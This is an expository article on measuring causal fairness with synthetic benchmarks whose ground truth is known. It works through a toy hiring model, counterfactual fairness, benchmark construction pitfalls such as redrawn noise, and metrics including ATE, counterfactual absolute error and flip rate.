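# Measuring causal fairness on synthetic benchmarks with known ground truth

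## Causal models, counterfactuals and fairness

Causal fairness is the study of whether a protected attribute, such as race or sex, influences a statistical model's predictions about people. Under one common definition, a model treats a person fairly if it would have made the same prediction had that person's attribute been different. Nobody can check this directly for a real applicant or defendant, because only one version of each person exists. Researchers therefore test their methods on synthetic benchmarks. They write the equations that produce an artificial population and generate each member with both values of the attribute, so they know the correct answer before they try any method.

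### Why a gap between groups is not enough

The easiest thing to measure is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' average predictions:

E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0]

Here A is the protected attribute (coded 0 or 1), Ŷ is the prediction, and E denotes an average. The same subtraction works for actual outcomes. Because the subtraction requires no theory of how the data arose, it does not show whether the attribute caused the difference.

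Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate the problem with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than for women. They give two models that could explain the gap. In the first, gender affects only the choice of department. Men apply to a science department with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5, and the university admits 80 percent of science applicants but only 10 percent of applicants to arts and humanities. The resulting admission rates are 59 percent for men and 45 percent for women. In the second, the department makes no difference, and the university admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women. Both models produce a 14-point gap, but the university penalizes women for their gender only in the second. A breakdown by department would distinguish the two models,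 but only if someone suspects that the department matters and the data record it.

Researchers classify gaps in outcomes between groups by how they arise. A direct effect runs from the protected attribute to the outcome, as when an admissions officer marks women down because of their sex. An indirect effect runs through something the attribute influences, such as the applicant's choice of department. A spurious effect comes from causes that the attribute and the outcome share.

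A disparity can have several causes at once. Courts in Broward County, Florida, use a machine-learned score to predict reoffending, and Plečko and Bareinboim report a gap of 9 percentage points between non-white and white people in how often it labels them high risk. Some of that gap could come from race itself, some from prior offence counts, and some from age, which is correlated with race in the data but not caused by it. The split also matters in American law, where disparate treatment concerns direct use of an attribute such as race, while disparate impact concerns neutral-looking rules with unequal results, which an employer may be able to defend as a business necessity.

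*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) distinguishes whether a disparity exists from why it exists, and argues that measures of association cannot uncover the mechanism behind it, even with unlimited data.

### The missing half of the data

An analyst would need two outcomes for the same person, one under each value of the attribute, to know whether the attribute made a difference to that person. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the old one. *Causal Inference* (2025) treats this as a missing-data problem in which every row of the table lacks at least one of its two outcomes.

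Holland describes two ways to address this problem. A scientist can assume that units are alike or stable over time, so that yesterday's reading from a machine can substitute for the reading it would have given today. Or a statistician can estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by giving the treatment to some people and withholding it from others. The second approach works best when the experimenter assigns the treatment at random, but nobody can assign race or sex at random.

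Holland held that race and gender cannot be causes, because a cause must be something that each unit could have undergone or escaped. Schooling qualifies, but he counts a pupil's race as a property that could not have been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the definition of that name, calls this kind of denial counterproductive. It treats an imagined change of race as shorthand for several narrower changes, each of which might be feasible alone even if nobody could make them all together. For example, experiments that randomise the names on job applications change the race that an employer perceives.

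The reply seems right, but the analyst still has to choose which change to consider. Changing the name on an application doesn't alter the applicant's schooling, whereas changing the applicant's race from birth might, and the two changes can have quite different effects. A simulator's equations specify which change is meant, but outside a simulator the analyst has to argue for one.

### A hiring model and one applicant

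The tool for reasoning about such changes is the structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the framework, each variable Vᵢ has an equation of the form

Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ ("parents") stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ and uᵢ for its noise term. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word, since it covers everything about an individual that the equations take as given, including things as substantial as talent. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine everything else. A person in such a model is, in effect, a list of noise values.

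A small invented example, about a company that hires by test score, has five variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Protected attribute | 0 or 1, by a fair coin |
| U | Skill | 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal chance |
| Q | Shift applied for | 0 or 1, by a fair coin |
| X | Test score | X = U + 2A |
| Y | Outcome (1 if hired) | Y = 1 if X is at least 3, otherwise 0 |

A, U and Q are independent of one another. The test gives everyone in group 1 two extra points unrelated to skill, and the company hires on the score. The shift affects nothing, though a predictor might still use it as a feature. The attribute A affects hiring only through the score, so its whole effect is indirect. There is no spurious effect because A is exogenous, meaning it shares no causes with the other variables.

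An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Intervening on A, for example, means replacing the coin toss with A = 1. This differs from selecting the people who already have A = 1. If age influenced both the attribute and the score, that selection would also change the mix of ages, but the intervention would not.

A counterfactual goes further than an intervention because it concerns a particular person about whom we already know something. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) computes it in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. For example, an applicant from group 0 might have scored 1 and not got the job.

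1. **Infer the noise.** The score equation gives U = X − 2A = 1 − 0, so the applicant's skill is 1. The shift Q stays as recorded.
2. **Change the attribute.** Replace the coin toss for A with A = 1, and keep every other equation.
3. **Recompute.** The score becomes 1 + 2 = 3. That meets the threshold, so Y becomes 1.

The same applicant, with the same skill, would have scored 3 instead of 1 and would have got the job.

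When the attribute A changes, the score has to change with it, because the score is a consequence of A. Editing only the A column of a spreadsheet and leaving the score at 1 is an easy mistake to make. It would produce a group 1 applicant with a score of 1, who cannot exist in the model because the lowest score in group 1 is 2.

The inference in step 1 was exact because the score and A together determine the skill. Often the evidence is weaker. Suppose we know only that a group 0 applicant did not get the job. The skill could then be 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third. With A = 1 the scores would be 2, 3 and 4, and two of the three reach the threshold, so the applicant would have got the job with probability two thirds. In general, abduction produces a distribution over the noise terms, and the remaining steps carry that distribution through the altered equations.

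### Individual effects, averages and counterfactual fairness

Write Y₁(u) for the outcome of a person with noise values u when an intervention sets A to 1, and Y₀(u) for the outcome when it sets A to 0. The individual effect is the difference:

Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)

It is 1 − 0 = 1 for the applicant above and 0 for someone with skill 3, because scores of 3 and 5 both suffice for that person.

The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of the individual effects over the population:

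ATE = E[Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)] = E[Y₁(u)] − E[Y₀(u)]

The second form makes Holland's averaging approach possible, because the two means can be estimated from different people. When the attribute is exogenous, as in the hiring model, the two groups differ only in A and its consequences, so the difference between their average outcomes equals the ATE. If A and the outcome share causes, this difference may not equal the ATE.

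Two versions of the ATE matter for fairness. The base ATE uses actual outcomes, as in the formula above, and describes the world that produced the data. The prediction ATE replaces those outcomes with the predictions Ŷ₁(u) and Ŷ₀(u) and describes the predictor. A hiring record can have a large base ATE while a predictor trained on it has a prediction ATE of zero. Many fairness methods aim, roughly, to produce such a predictor.

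Counterfactual fairness is a demand on each individual. Kusner and colleagues require that, for a person with attribute a and other recorded features x,

P(Ŷ₀ = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ₁ = y | x, a) for every possible prediction y

Both sides condition on the same evidence about the same person, and only the intervention differs. The definition uses probabilities because the evidence may leave the noise uncertain. When the noise values are known and the predictor is deterministic, the natural requirement is Ŷ₀(u) = Ŷ₁(u) for every u. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this unit-level reading, which holds the noise fixed, from a population-level one that compares whole distributions of predictions. A simulator makes the stricter unit-level reading practical, and "counterfactual fairness" has that meaning from here on.

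Under this definition, a predictor that ignores A can be unfair, and one that uses A can be fair. A predictor that forecasts a hire whenever the score is at least 3 never uses A, but its forecast for the applicant above flips from 0 to 1 under the intervention, so it is unfair. Another predictor computes X − 2A and forecasts a hire when the result is at least 2. It uses A only to subtract the two unearned points, which leaves skill. The intervention does not change skill, so this predictor is fair. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Pricing by car colour alone penalises that race. In a linear version of the example, a regression on both colour and race recovers aggressiveness and is counterfactually fair.

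The treatment of people with equal scores is more contentious. A group 0 applicant who scores 3 has skill 3, and a group 1 applicant who scores 3 has skill 1, so the fair predictor accepts the first and rejects the second. Anyone who thinks that equal scores deserve equal treatment will call that discrimination. Kusner and colleagues answer that this comparison is between two different people, whereas their definition compares a person with the same person under another value of A. That answers the charge of inconsistency but not the moral question, which depends on whether the two extra points are an artefact of the test or something the employer may legitimately reward. For cases where the employer may reward them, they offer a variant that rules out only the causal paths an analyst has judged unfair, a judgement that cannot be derived from the model's equations.

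### What a simulator supplies

With real records, the causal model needed for the abduction step is not given. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses both synthetic and real data. For the synthetic sets, it computes counterfactuals from the published equations by changing A in the equation for X and holding the noise terms fixed. For a set of law school records, it first fits a causal model to the data and then computes the counterfactuals from the fitted model.

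Kusner and colleagues had done something similar with a survey of 21,790 law students. They assumed that race, sex and a hidden variable, knowledge, influenced grades and test scores. They fitted that model and sampled students from it with their recorded attributes and with altered ones. The predictions of an ordinary regression shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex did, because sex had very little influence on grades and test scores in the fitted model. The finding about sex is therefore only as reliable as the model's estimated weights, and the survey contains no counterfactual students to check them against.

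*CasualSynth* (2026), which describes a generator of synthetic data, states that a simulator that stores each unit's noise values can compute that unit's counterfactual without error, but that the answer is true of the world only if the model faithfully represents the process that produced the data. Researchers who invented the process satisfy this condition automatically. They can run each person through the equations twice and compute the individual effect that Holland showed to be unobservable. For real people, they would have to infer the equations from data that may not determine them uniquely.

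An analyst with such a simulator can determine whether a predictor's group gap comes from the attribute or from something correlated with it, and which of several predictors changes its output least for individuals when the attribute is switched. The analyst can also compare a causal method's estimated counterfactuals with the true ones and reject the method if its estimates are wrong. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because, as *ProCause* (2025) cautions, strong results on synthetic data may not carry over to real settings. Passing can justify trying the method on real records, but not certifying a deployed hiring system as fair.

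## Building a benchmark whose causal quantities are known

The code for a causal fairness benchmark can be very short. The hardest parts are choosing the equations and avoiding mistakes that make the stored answers wrong but leave the data looking normal.

### From noise terms to paired records

The designer of a benchmark works through five steps.

1. Choose a graph that shows which variables directly affect which, write an equation for each variable, and give each noise term a probability distribution.
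2. Draw a value of every noise term for every simulated person, once, and save the draws.
3. Compute the factual data by running the equations in causal order, so that each variable's causes have values before it does.
4. Switch each person's A to the other value and run the equations again with the saved noise.
5. Store both versions, the noise terms and the graph.

*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) defines a counterfactual sample in the same way and illustrates it with a model of law students. In the model, a student's earlier grade average is the sum of a constant, a weight times race, a weight times sex, and a noise term. Changing race from q to q′ changes the grade average by w(q′ − q), where w is the weight on race, and the noise cancels. Subtraction recovers the noise here, as it did for the hiring applicant, only because the noise is added to the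 other terms. For other equations, when nobody has saved the noise, Zuo and colleagues suggest training a neural network to infer a distribution for it.

In the hiring model, A and skill U have eight equally likely combinations. The shift Q affects nothing, so the table leaves it out.

| A | Skill U | Score X | Hired Y | Score with A switched | Hired with A switched | Fair label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
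| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Averages over these eight rows have no sampling error. When A is 1, three of the four skill levels lead to a job, and when A is 0 only one does, so the base ATE is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A method under test receives only A, the shift, the factual score and the factual outcome, which is what a real employer would have. The designer keeps the other columns to evaluate the method.

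### Fair labels

The last column holds the fair label, which is the outcome after the designer deletes A's influence. In the hiring model, the designer drops the term 2A from the score equation. The score then equals skill, and only applicants with skill 3 reach the threshold.

A fair label differs from a counterfactual outcome, though the two are easy to confuse. The group 0 applicant with skill 1 would have got the job in group 1, so their counterfactual outcome is 1. If nobody received extra points, skill 1 would be too low in either group, so the fair label is 0. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) describe the general difference. In their fair world, people keep their attribute but it has no causal effects, whereas a counterfactual world changes a person's attribute and keeps the causal relationships. With three groups, each person would have two counterfactual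 outcomes but only one fair label.

The result of deleting a term depends on how the designer codes the groups. Suppose the codes are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and the score equation is X = U + 1 + A. Every applicant has the same score as before, and the hiring process is the same. But deleting A now leaves X = U + 1, so applicants with skill 2 also get a fair label of 1. The share of people with a positive fair label rises from 25 to 50 percent.

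Robertson and colleagues train FairPFN, a neural network, to predict fair labels. They generate these labels by running the equations a second time with the outgoing weights of the protected attribute A set to zero. They give the two groups arbitrary numerical codes during generation and convert the codes to a binary variable only afterwards, so a fair label may not match how either group is treated.

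*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) instead names a reference group and applies that group's equations to everyone. In the hiring model, only skill 3 gets a positive fair label if group 0 is the reference, but skills 1, 2 and 3 all do if group 1 is. The causal model doesn't determine which reference is right, because that depends on which group's treatment should count as normal. A benchmark's documentation should state which reference group it uses.

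Fair labels also change which predictions count as accurate. Predicting a hire whenever the score is at least 3 matches the factual outcome in all eight rows of the table, but the fair label in only six. Predicting a hire only at skill 3 matches the factual outcome in six rows and the fair label in all eight. Leininger and colleagues argue on this basis that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy on biased outcomes. Their argument assumes, as they state, that differences between the groups' real outcomes come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. If the designer considers a source of some of the difference legitimate, deleting all of A's influence removes too much.

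The designer can delete fewer arrows from the causal graph. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) applied three fairness definitions to ten generators of synthetic data, and each definition removes a different set of arrows from the generator's graph. The choice of definition affects how useful the data remain. Classifiers trained on the altered data lost about 0.08 in AUC on average under one definition and about 0.16 under demographic parity. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) "Fair labels" can therefore refer to different things in two benchmarks, and readers can't tell unless each benchmark lists the arrows its designer deleted.

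### Hand-written, random and semi-synthetic models

Hand-written equations are the easiest to check. A reader can verify the hiring table by hand, and a designer can study one source of bias at a time, as Robertson and colleagues do in six hand-written cases. But a few chosen equations may happen to suit a particular method. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers usually design such tests to evaluate their own methods, and that a simulation can include only the features its designer knows how to model. Many published simulations also use simple forms, such as additive noise, and never vary settings such as the graph. Johansson (2024), in *IncomeSCM*, adds that hand design scales poorly because a larger system requires much more domain knowledge.

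With a random generator, the designer sets limits and a program chooses the graph and the equations within them. A method can then be tested on hundreds of models that nobody picked with that method in mind. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,600 randomly generated models with eleven hand-written ones that later papers had reused as a benchmark. On measures of the equations and the resulting distributions, the eleven were clustered in a small part of the range, though their graphs were already fairly diverse. The comparison is a little lopsided, since 9,600 models will usually spread further than eleven, and the plotting technique does not preserve distances. Still, it supports the worry that a handful of hand-written models represents little of the possible variety. A drawback of random generation is that the variables have no meaning, so nobody can judge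 whether an equation is a reasonable account of, say, a test score.

Semi-synthetic data retain some of the detail of real records. Johansson built a simulator from the Adult dataset, a US census extract that has 30,162 complete rows and is common in fairness research. Johansson drew the causal graph by hand, fitted equations to the records where the necessary variables were available, and designed the rest, including those for how people's circumstances change from year to year. To find the true effect of a year of full-time study on later income, Johansson simulated the same people twice with the same random seed, once with everyone studying and once with no one.

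The benchmark is only partly realistic. The fitted equation for weekly working hours explains 28 percent of the variance, and the rest is noise. Wives make up 13.5 percent of the simulated population but 4.7 percent of the census extract. The causal graph is also an assumption. In Johansson's version, education affects marital status, while a very similar published graph reverses that arrow, and the census records alone may not be enough to determine which is right.

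Some researchers keep all the real features and simulate only the outcome, which takes less work. This suits studies of medical treatments, where the features usually precede the treatment and would have been the same without it. It suits fairness less well, because the protected attribute affects many of the features. For example, if the test scores are real and only the hiring decision is simulated, nobody knows what score an applicant would have had in the other group. A designer who wants complete pairs of factual and counterfactual records has to simulate every feature downstream of the protected attribute.

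Poinsot and colleagues argue that semi-synthetic data are as open to bias from the designer's choices as fully synthetic data. That seems right, so starting from real records is, on its own, a weak reason to trust a benchmark. Hand-written cases make a good first test because a wrong answer is easy to trace. Random models are better for finding where a method starts to fail, and semi-synthetic data become useful once the designer has a particular application in mind.

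### Sampling models at random with CausalProfiler

CausalProfiler, which Panayiotou and colleagues revised in 2026, is an open-source random generator for testing causal methods in general. The user declares a "space of interest", which consists of classes of causal models, queries and data. The model settings include the number of variables, the expected number of arrows, the share of hidden variables, and whether the equations are linear, small neural networks or lookup tables. The program samples a model from this space, generates records from it, samples queries about it, and computes each query's true value.

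The program puts the variables in order and draws arrows only from earlier ones to later ones, which prevents circular causation. For categorical variables, it divides the range of each noise term into regions and gives each region its own lookup table from causes to effect. The hiring model has this form if we ignore the score and look only at A and the outcome. At skill 0, neither group gets the job. At skills 1 and 2, only group 1 gets it, and at skill 3, both groups do. A table that favoured group 0 is also possible, but no skill level in this model uses it.

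The generator supports three types of query. For an ATE, the program draws noise values, runs the model with the treatment at one value, runs it again with the same noise and the treatment at another value, and takes the difference between the average outcomes. The "true" value is therefore an estimate, but a very good one if the program draws enough noise values. In the hiring model, 100,000 draws would give the base ATE a standard error of about 0.0016.

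A conditional ATE restricts each of the two runs to units that have a given value of some other variable in that run. A counterfactual total effect selects people by their factual records, then follows those same people through both runs. The two can differ sharply when the other variable is a consequence of A. Consider applicants with a score of 3:

- With everyone in group 1, the people who score 3 have skill 1. With everyone in group 0, they have skill 3. All of them get the job, so the conditional ATE is 0.
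- The people who actually scored 3 are half skill 1 and half skill 3. In group 1 all of them would get the job, and in group 0 only half would, so the counterfactual total effect is 0.5.

The conditional ATE here compares different people and misses the effect of the extra points entirely. The counterfactual total effect is the relevant query for individual fairness.

By default, the generator may pick any observed variable as the treatment, including one with causes of its own, so a fairness researcher who wants an exogenous protected attribute has to supply a suitable graph and specify the query. The queries concern variables inside the model, so the researcher also has to add the predictor's output to the model before measuring the predictor's fairness.

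Panayiotou and colleagues checked the generator at three levels. They first tested whether variables that should be independent according to the graph were independent in samples of 50,000 records. Of 7,070 tests, 5.4 percent failed. They then tested the rules of do-calculus, which state when an analyst may drop an intervention or replace it with an observation, and 5.55 percent of 13,612 tests failed. They attribute most of the failures to chance. This is plausible for the independence tests, because each one combined many smaller tests, and at least 350 of the 382 failures were each caused by just one smaller test failing. With this failure rate, a rare bug could still go unnoticed.

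The third check was stricter because, with the noise fixed, counterfactuals should obey certain axioms exactly, with no allowance for chance. Under one axiom, forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Every test passed. However, all three checks used categorical variables with none hidden, so they are weaker evidence about models with continuous or hidden variables.

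The generator also guarantees coverage, meaning that every causal dataset in the declared space has a nonzero probability of appearing. The proof holds only for models made of lookup tables, and only when the program includes every possible table for every variable. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible tables, so the guarantee is practical only for small models. It does not apply to the default settings, which use linear equations.

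Even where the guarantee holds, a case may appear rarely, or not at all in a finite run. The 9,600 sampled models had three to five variables each. With 30 percent of the variables hidden, 83 percent of the models contained no hidden common cause, and with 10 percent hidden, none contained one. Panayiotou and colleagues recommend larger and denser graphs for studying hidden causes, and warn that linear relationships rarely appear unless the user requests them. Anyone who reports a method's average error over such a sample should therefore also report what the sample contained.

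### Two construction errors

When the program is rerun with A switched to generate the counterfactual data, it must reuse each person's original noise. The most common mistake is to draw new noise, which makes the "counterfactual" row describe a different person. Consider a predictor that outputs the probability 0.1 + 0.15U, which depends only on skill, U. It is counterfactually fair, so its counterfactual absolute error (AE), the size of the difference between a person's two predictions, should be 0 for everyone. With redrawn noise, the two predictions use independent skill values that differ by 1.25 on average, so the mean AE is 0.15 × 1.25 = 0.1875.

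Mistakenly redrawing the noise also makes an unfair predictor look better relative to a fair one. If the predictor uses the score instead of skill and outputs 0.1 + 0.15X, its true mean AE is 0.30, but the measured value with redrawn noise is about 0.32. The gap between the fair and unfair predictors shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.13. A predictor that gives everyone the same number would still have a mean AE of 0, so the faulty benchmark would rank it above a fair predictor that uses skill.

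A designer who checks only the ATE would miss this error. The fair predictor's prediction ATE is still 0, apart from sampling error, because redrawing the noise leaves the distribution of skill unchanged.

Reusing the random seed does not always solve the problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why with an epidemic simulation. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs one. If vaccinated people require an extra draw to decide whether the vaccine works, every later event receives a different number than it would have without vaccination, even if the vaccine has no effect. The same can happen in a fairness benchmark if, for example, only members of one group go through a second interview with a random result.

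Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from the seed and an identifier for the event, so that the same event always receives the same number. For a simple table of applicants, it is enough to save the noise drawn in step 2 and reuse it. They also describe a placebo check, which makes a change that should have no effect and tests whether any outcome changes. If one does, the noise is misaligned between runs, but passing the check does not prove that everything is correct.

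The other error arises when a designer turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no outcome. Designers often cut the score at its mean, and the mistake is to calculate a new mean for each version of the data. In the hiring model, scores average 1.5 when everyone is in group 0 and 3.5 when everyone is in group 1. Cutting each version at its own mean gives the job to the same half of the applicants both times, those with skill 2 or 3. The base ATE comes out as 0 instead of 0.5 because the cut-off rises by the same two points as the scores.

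A balanced dataset can hide this error. When the groups are equal in size, the factual and switched scores both average 2.5, so the two cut-offs agree. They can differ when one group is larger. The placebo check would also miss the error, because a change with no effect leaves the mean unchanged. Rescaling each version separately, for instance by subtracting its own mean, introduces the same error into the scores themselves.

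The designer should fix one cut-off and apply it to every version, including the one that produces the fair labels. Robertson and colleagues do this when they generate training data for FairPFN, applying a single randomly drawn cut-off to both the biased and the fair outcomes. In the hiring model, the cut-off could be the mean of the factual scores, 2.5, which separates scores of 2 from scores of 3, as the company's own rule does.

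## Computing the average treatment effect and the counterfactual error

A benchmark built in this way stores two versions of every applicant. To measure a predictor's fairness, a researcher runs the trained predictor on both versions and compares the results. The arithmetic is simple, but researchers use "average treatment effect" (ATE) for several quantities, and "counterfactual error" can mean either a predictor's unfairness or a causal method's inaccuracy.

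### Effects on outcomes, effects on predictions, and errors

The base ATE concerns outcomes:

Base ATE = E[Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)]

It answers how much the attribute changes what happens to people, on average, and in the hiring model it is 0.5.

The prediction ATE concerns predictions:

Prediction ATE = E[Ŷ₁(u) − Ŷ₀(u)]

The fairness measure is the average treatment effect, which is how much the attribute changes a predictor's forecasts on average. It can range from −1 to 1 when the forecasts are probabilities.

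The third number is an error, the gap between a causal method's estimate of an effect and the true value. In a survey of such tests, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms*, give the usual formula for M experiments:

Mean absolute error of the estimated ATE = (1/M) Σⱼ |τ̂ⱼ − τⱼ|

Here τⱼ is the true ATE in experiment j and τ̂ⱼ is the estimate. The formula measures how well the method recovers average effects. Many researchers square the differences instead, which gives large misses more weight. Panayiotou and colleagues did this when testing four methods on randomly generated models. On one set of linear models, the lowest mean squared error was 0.153, but the same method's worst result was 33.98. Most of its errors were small and a few were very large, so the spread of the errors is worth reporting along with the mean.

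Suppose the true base ATE of the hiring model is 0.5, a causal method estimates it at 0.45, and the company uses a predictor that depends only on skill. The prediction ATE is then 0, and the error in the estimated ATE is 0.05. A reader who finds "ATE: 0.05" in a results table could think that the attribute has a weak effect on hiring, that the predictor is nearly fair, or that the causal method is fairly accurate, so the table should name the quantity in full.

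### Unfairness and inaccuracy for one person

The counterfactual absolute error, or AE, compares one person's two predictions:

AE(u) = |Ŷ₁(u) − Ŷ₀(u)|

The AE measures how much a person's prediction depends on the attribute. Robertson and colleagues examine how the AE is distributed across people, which shows whether a few individuals have much larger errors than the rest. The usual summary is the mean AE, which Zuo and colleagues also compute for each group. For an ordinary model of the census income data, they found a mean AE of about 0.19 for one sex and 0.25 for the other.

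Counterfactual estimation error compares a reconstructed value with the true one. For the test score,

Counterfactual estimation error = |X̂′ − X′|

where X′ is the applicant's true score with the attribute switched and X̂′ is a method's estimate of it. The same formula works for any other variable. It answers how accurately the method reconstructs what would have happened, and it can be zero for a method that someone then uses to audit a very unfair predictor.

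A related error concerns individual effects. Cheng and colleagues define the "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect", or PEHE, as

PEHE = (1/n) Σᵢ [(Y₁(uᵢ) − Y₀(uᵢ)) − τ̂(xᵢ)]²

where τ̂(xᵢ) is the estimated effect for a person with features xᵢ. Despite the word "precision", lower values are better. In the hiring model, the individual effect is 0 at skills 0 and 3 and 1 at skills 1 and 2. A method that estimates 0.5 for everyone gets the ATE exactly right, but it misses every individual by 0.5 and has a PEHE of 0.25.

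Unfairness and inaccuracy are easy to confuse because an AE calculated from bad counterfactuals is itself wrong. Take the spreadsheet mistake of editing only the A column. For the group 0 applicant who scored 1, the edit leaves the score at 1 when it should be 3, which is a counterfactual estimation error of 2. Now use the edited records to audit two predictors:

- The predictor 0.1 + 0.15X does not use A, so its output does not change and its AE appears to be 0. The true AE is 0.30.
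- The predictor 0.1 + 0.15(X − 2A) subtracts two points that the edit never added, so its AE appears to be 0.30. The true AE is 0.

The audit misclassifies both the fair and the unfair predictor. An analyst can detect this error when the benchmark stores the true counterfactuals, but with real records would have only the edited versions.

Smaller errors in estimating counterfactuals affect the AE less, and sometimes this effect has a known limit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, study a method that averages a person's factual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. With true counterfactuals, both versions of the person receive the same average, so the AE is 0. With estimated counterfactuals, they prove that the mean AE is at most L × ε, where ε is the largest estimation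 error and L is the most the prediction can change per unit change in the features.

For the predictor 0.1 + 0.15X, L is 0.15. If every estimated score is within one point of the truth, the mean AE after averaging is at most 0.15. The spreadsheet mistake produces an error of two points, so the limit is 0.30, and the mean AE reaches it. The edited score equals the original score, so the method averages two identical predictions and leaves the prediction unchanged.

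Zhou and colleagues also added random errors of increasing size to true counterfactuals in a simulation. Fairness and accuracy both tended to get worse as the errors grew, for their own method and for two others that rely on counterfactual information. Such an experiment needs both estimation error, which the researcher varies, and AE, which the researcher measures as the result.

### Four predictors in the hiring model

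The following four predictors each output a number between 0 and 1, which the company reads as the probability that an applicant should be hired.

1. **Score:** 0.1 + 0.15X
2. **Skill:** 0.1 + 0.15(X − 2A)
3. **Constant:** 0.5
4. **Shift:** 0.5 + 0.2(2A − 1)(2Q − 1)

The second is called the skill predictor because X − 2A equals U. The fourth is an odd rule that uses the shift an applicant asked for. It outputs 0.7 when A and Q are equal and 0.3 when they differ.

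For a group 0 applicant with skill 1 who applied for shift 1, switching A raises the score from 1 to 3 and leaves the skill and shift unchanged. The score predictor's output rises from 0.25 to 0.55. The skill predictor's output stays at 0.25, and the constant predictor's stays at 0.5. The shift predictor's output rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but if the same applicant had applied for shift 0, that output would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.3.

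Repeating this for all sixteen combinations of A, U and Q gives exact values. If the company accepts everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5, the flip rate is the share of applicants whose decision changes.

| Predictor | Prediction ATE | Mean AE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2. Skill | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3. Constant | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4. Shift | 0 | 0.40 | 100% |

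The score predictor gives every applicant an extra 0.30 in group 1, since 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. Every score moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the ATE and the mean AE agree. The flip rate is below 100 percent because the extra 0.30 changes the decision only for applicants near the cut-off. Applicants with skill 0 fail in either group and those with skill 3 pass in either group, so decisions flip only for applicants with skill 1 or 2.

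With the shift predictor, half the applicants gain 0.40 from being in group 1 and the other half lose 0.40. These gains and losses cancel in the ATE, even though group membership changes the decision for every applicant. The mean AE is 0.40 because it averages the absolute values, which don't cancel.

The order of subtraction matters for the ATE, which is the average of the prediction under A = 1 minus the prediction under A = 0. If a dataset has factual predictions in one column and switched predictions in another, the researcher must reverse the subtraction for one of the groups. Subtracting the columns in the same order for both groups gives the wrong answer for the score predictor. Switching raises the predictions of group 0 by 0.30 and lowers those of group 1 by 0.30, so the average is 0 when the groups are the same size. The AE is the same in either order.

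Because A is exogenous in this model, each predictor's demographic parity gap equals its prediction ATE. A researcher with only the factual data could therefore calculate the first column of the table, but the other two columns require both versions of each applicant.

### Other names and related measures

"Total effect" is a confusing term in this literature because it has two definitions. Plečko and Bareinboim define it as a signed difference, P(y₁) − P(y₀), which for predictions is the prediction ATE. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses this definition to divide a gap of about 19 percentage points between the sexes in the census income data into a total effect and a spurious part. Zuo et al. and Zhou et al. use "total effect" for the average of |Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₀|, which is the mean AE. The shift predictor has a total effect of 0 under the first definition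 and 0.40 under the second.

The flip rate is also called "counterfactual disparity" or "switch rate", which are the same metric according to *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026). *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) separates the flips by direction. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected people whom the predictor would accept after the switch, and the negative switch rate is the share of accepted people whom it would reject. Both are 50 percent for the score predictor. The applicants who would gain from switching are all in group 0, and those who would lose are all in group 1.

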